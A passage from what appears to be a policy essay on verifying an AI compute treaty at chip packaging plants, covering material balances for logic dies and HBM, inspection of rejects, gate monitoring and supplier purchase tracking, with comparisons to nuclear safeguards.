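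A material balance for logic dies shows how much depends on scrap. Suppose a declared plant assembles EMIB accelerators with one logic die and four HBM stacks each. Over some period, 100,000 logic dies enter and 90,000 leave in finished accelerators. The plant records the other 10,000 as scrap and has no stock at the beginning or end. The account balances:

100,000 = 90,000 + 10,000

But the balance depends on an accurate scrap record. If that record were false, up to 10,000 logic dies could have gone into undeclared packages. With one die per package, that would be enough for 10,000 accelerators. If these were as powerful as H100s, they could together exceed the draft treaty's training limit in a little more than a day. With two dies per package, there would be at most 5,000 accelerators.

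Comparing the logic dies with other parts lowers the limit. Suppose the plant rejected 2,000 of the dies before assembly and lost the other 8,000 in failed packages.

| | Logic dies | HBM stacks | Substrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the plant | 100,000 | 392,000 | 98,000 |
| Left in finished accelerators | 90,000 | 360,000 | 90,000 |
| Rejected before assembly | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost in failed packages | 8,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 |

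Ten thousand undeclared accelerators would need 40,000 HBM stacks, but only 32,000 are recorded as scrap, enough for at most 8,000 accelerators. Building more would require memory from outside the plant, which the HBM makers' sales records might reveal. A balance for several parts is also harder to falsify, because a false entry for one part has to agree with the entries for the others.

To close the rest of the gap, the agreement would have to require the plant to store every failed die and package until inspectors had counted them. The inspectors would then no longer depend on the written record. If they found 9,700 logic dies among the rejects instead of 10,000, only 300 dies would be unexplained, rather than all 10,000.

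Storing rejected packages would not be a serious burden. Even if each measured 100 mm by 100 mm by 5 mm, 10,000 would take up about half a cubic metre, not counting trays and boxes. The plant would also have to keep the remains of packages its engineers cut open to find faults.

Inspectors would need to check that the rejects were the parts described in the record. They could read the identifiers of dies that still respond, and X-ray or open others. A random sample would usually be enough. If 1,600 of the 10,000 rejects were not what the plant claimed, checking 18 would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 100 were not, inspectors would have to check about 300 for the same chance.

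Some rejected packages might still be usable, for example with one memory stack switched off. So after counting them, inspectors would have to either watch the plant destroy them or keep them under seal.

Dies are easier to account for than much of the material in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors have to measure nuclear material in powders and liquids, and every measurement has some error, so a small discrepancy may not mean that any material is missing. Dies can be counted individually, so an honest account of them should balance exactly.

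Inspectors should start counting before the dies reach the packaging plant. Intel's Penang complex will sort dies itself, so it may receive whole wafers and decide which dies are good. Inspectors who started with the good dies would have to trust the plant's figure for the bad ones. They could instead start with the wafers and the foundry's identifiers, so that every bad die would also need an explanation. At 64 dies per wafer, the 100,000 good dies would come from at least 1,563 wafers.

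### Watching the gates and the purchases

Inspectors also need to know that nothing enters or leaves the plant outside these accounts. Baker lists perimeter portal monitoring, in which inspectors stay at the exits and check everything that could contain a controlled item, among the nuclear methods for declared sites. From 1988, American inspectors did this at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

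Inspectors at a packaging plant's gates could count logic wafers, HBM and substrates going in, and accelerators and rejects coming out. They would learn little about the plant's process, which could make the method more acceptable to a company with trade secrets. But an HBM stack is about the size of a fingernail, whereas a missile stage fills a railway wagon, so inspectors would have to scan parcels and personal bags as well as lorries. Perimeter monitoring would therefore be a useful check on the material balance but could not replace it.

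Inspectors can count die attachments, final tests and rejects, or watch the gates, only at sites they know about. To find other sites, they need evidence from elsewhere. Baker lists procurement monitoring, which tracks what a state or company buys, among the methods that are not limited to declared sites.

Tracking purchases works well for packaging because a plant has to buy its most important parts from a few suppliers. HBM makers could report every customer and delivery address, and substrate makers could do the same for large or cavity substrates. Inspectors could also track sales of the machines that attach dies and test finished packages. If a company bought HBM but had no declared packaging plant, inspectors could ask why it needed the memory and visit the delivery address.

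Trade data give an idea of what counting HBM shipments might look like. Wang (2026) reported in July that AI demand was sending a growing share of South Korea's chip exports to Taiwan, where TSMC puts the HBM into packages. In August, DIGITIMES relayed an analysis of Korean export data that showed HBM shipments shifting sharply away from Taiwan and towards Malaysia. The two reports may cover different months and products.

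The shift fits a report from the same month, relayed by TrendForce, that some of TSMC's packaging orders were going to Intel's plants in Malaysia. The memory could also have gone there for storage or testing, and export data show the country but not the factory. Still, without visiting a plant, outsiders spotted a possible change in where packaging takes place. A treaty body with the suppliers' delivery records could investigate it much further.

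Purchase records work better for tracking HBM and logic dies than bridges, because bridges can be made in mature fabs, which sell wafers to thousands of companies. Using these records also requires suppliers to cooperate. If a state made its own HBM, logic dies and substrates, inspectors would have few foreign purchases to monitor and would need access to its domestic suppliers or the right to visit suspect sites at short notice.

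*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view about how to verify that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. It finds that no single technique is sufficient and proposes several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips. It also suggests that neutral verifiers could handle companies' data under methods that protect trade secrets. In packaging, a layered approach would mean tracking logic dies and HBM one by one and checking substrates mainly through totals and purchase records.

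Nuclear inspections show why both kinds of evidence are necessary. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections of its declared sites, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. Baker found no known major failures of the stronger system, which combines material accounts at declared facilities with intelligence and inspections aimed at secret ones.
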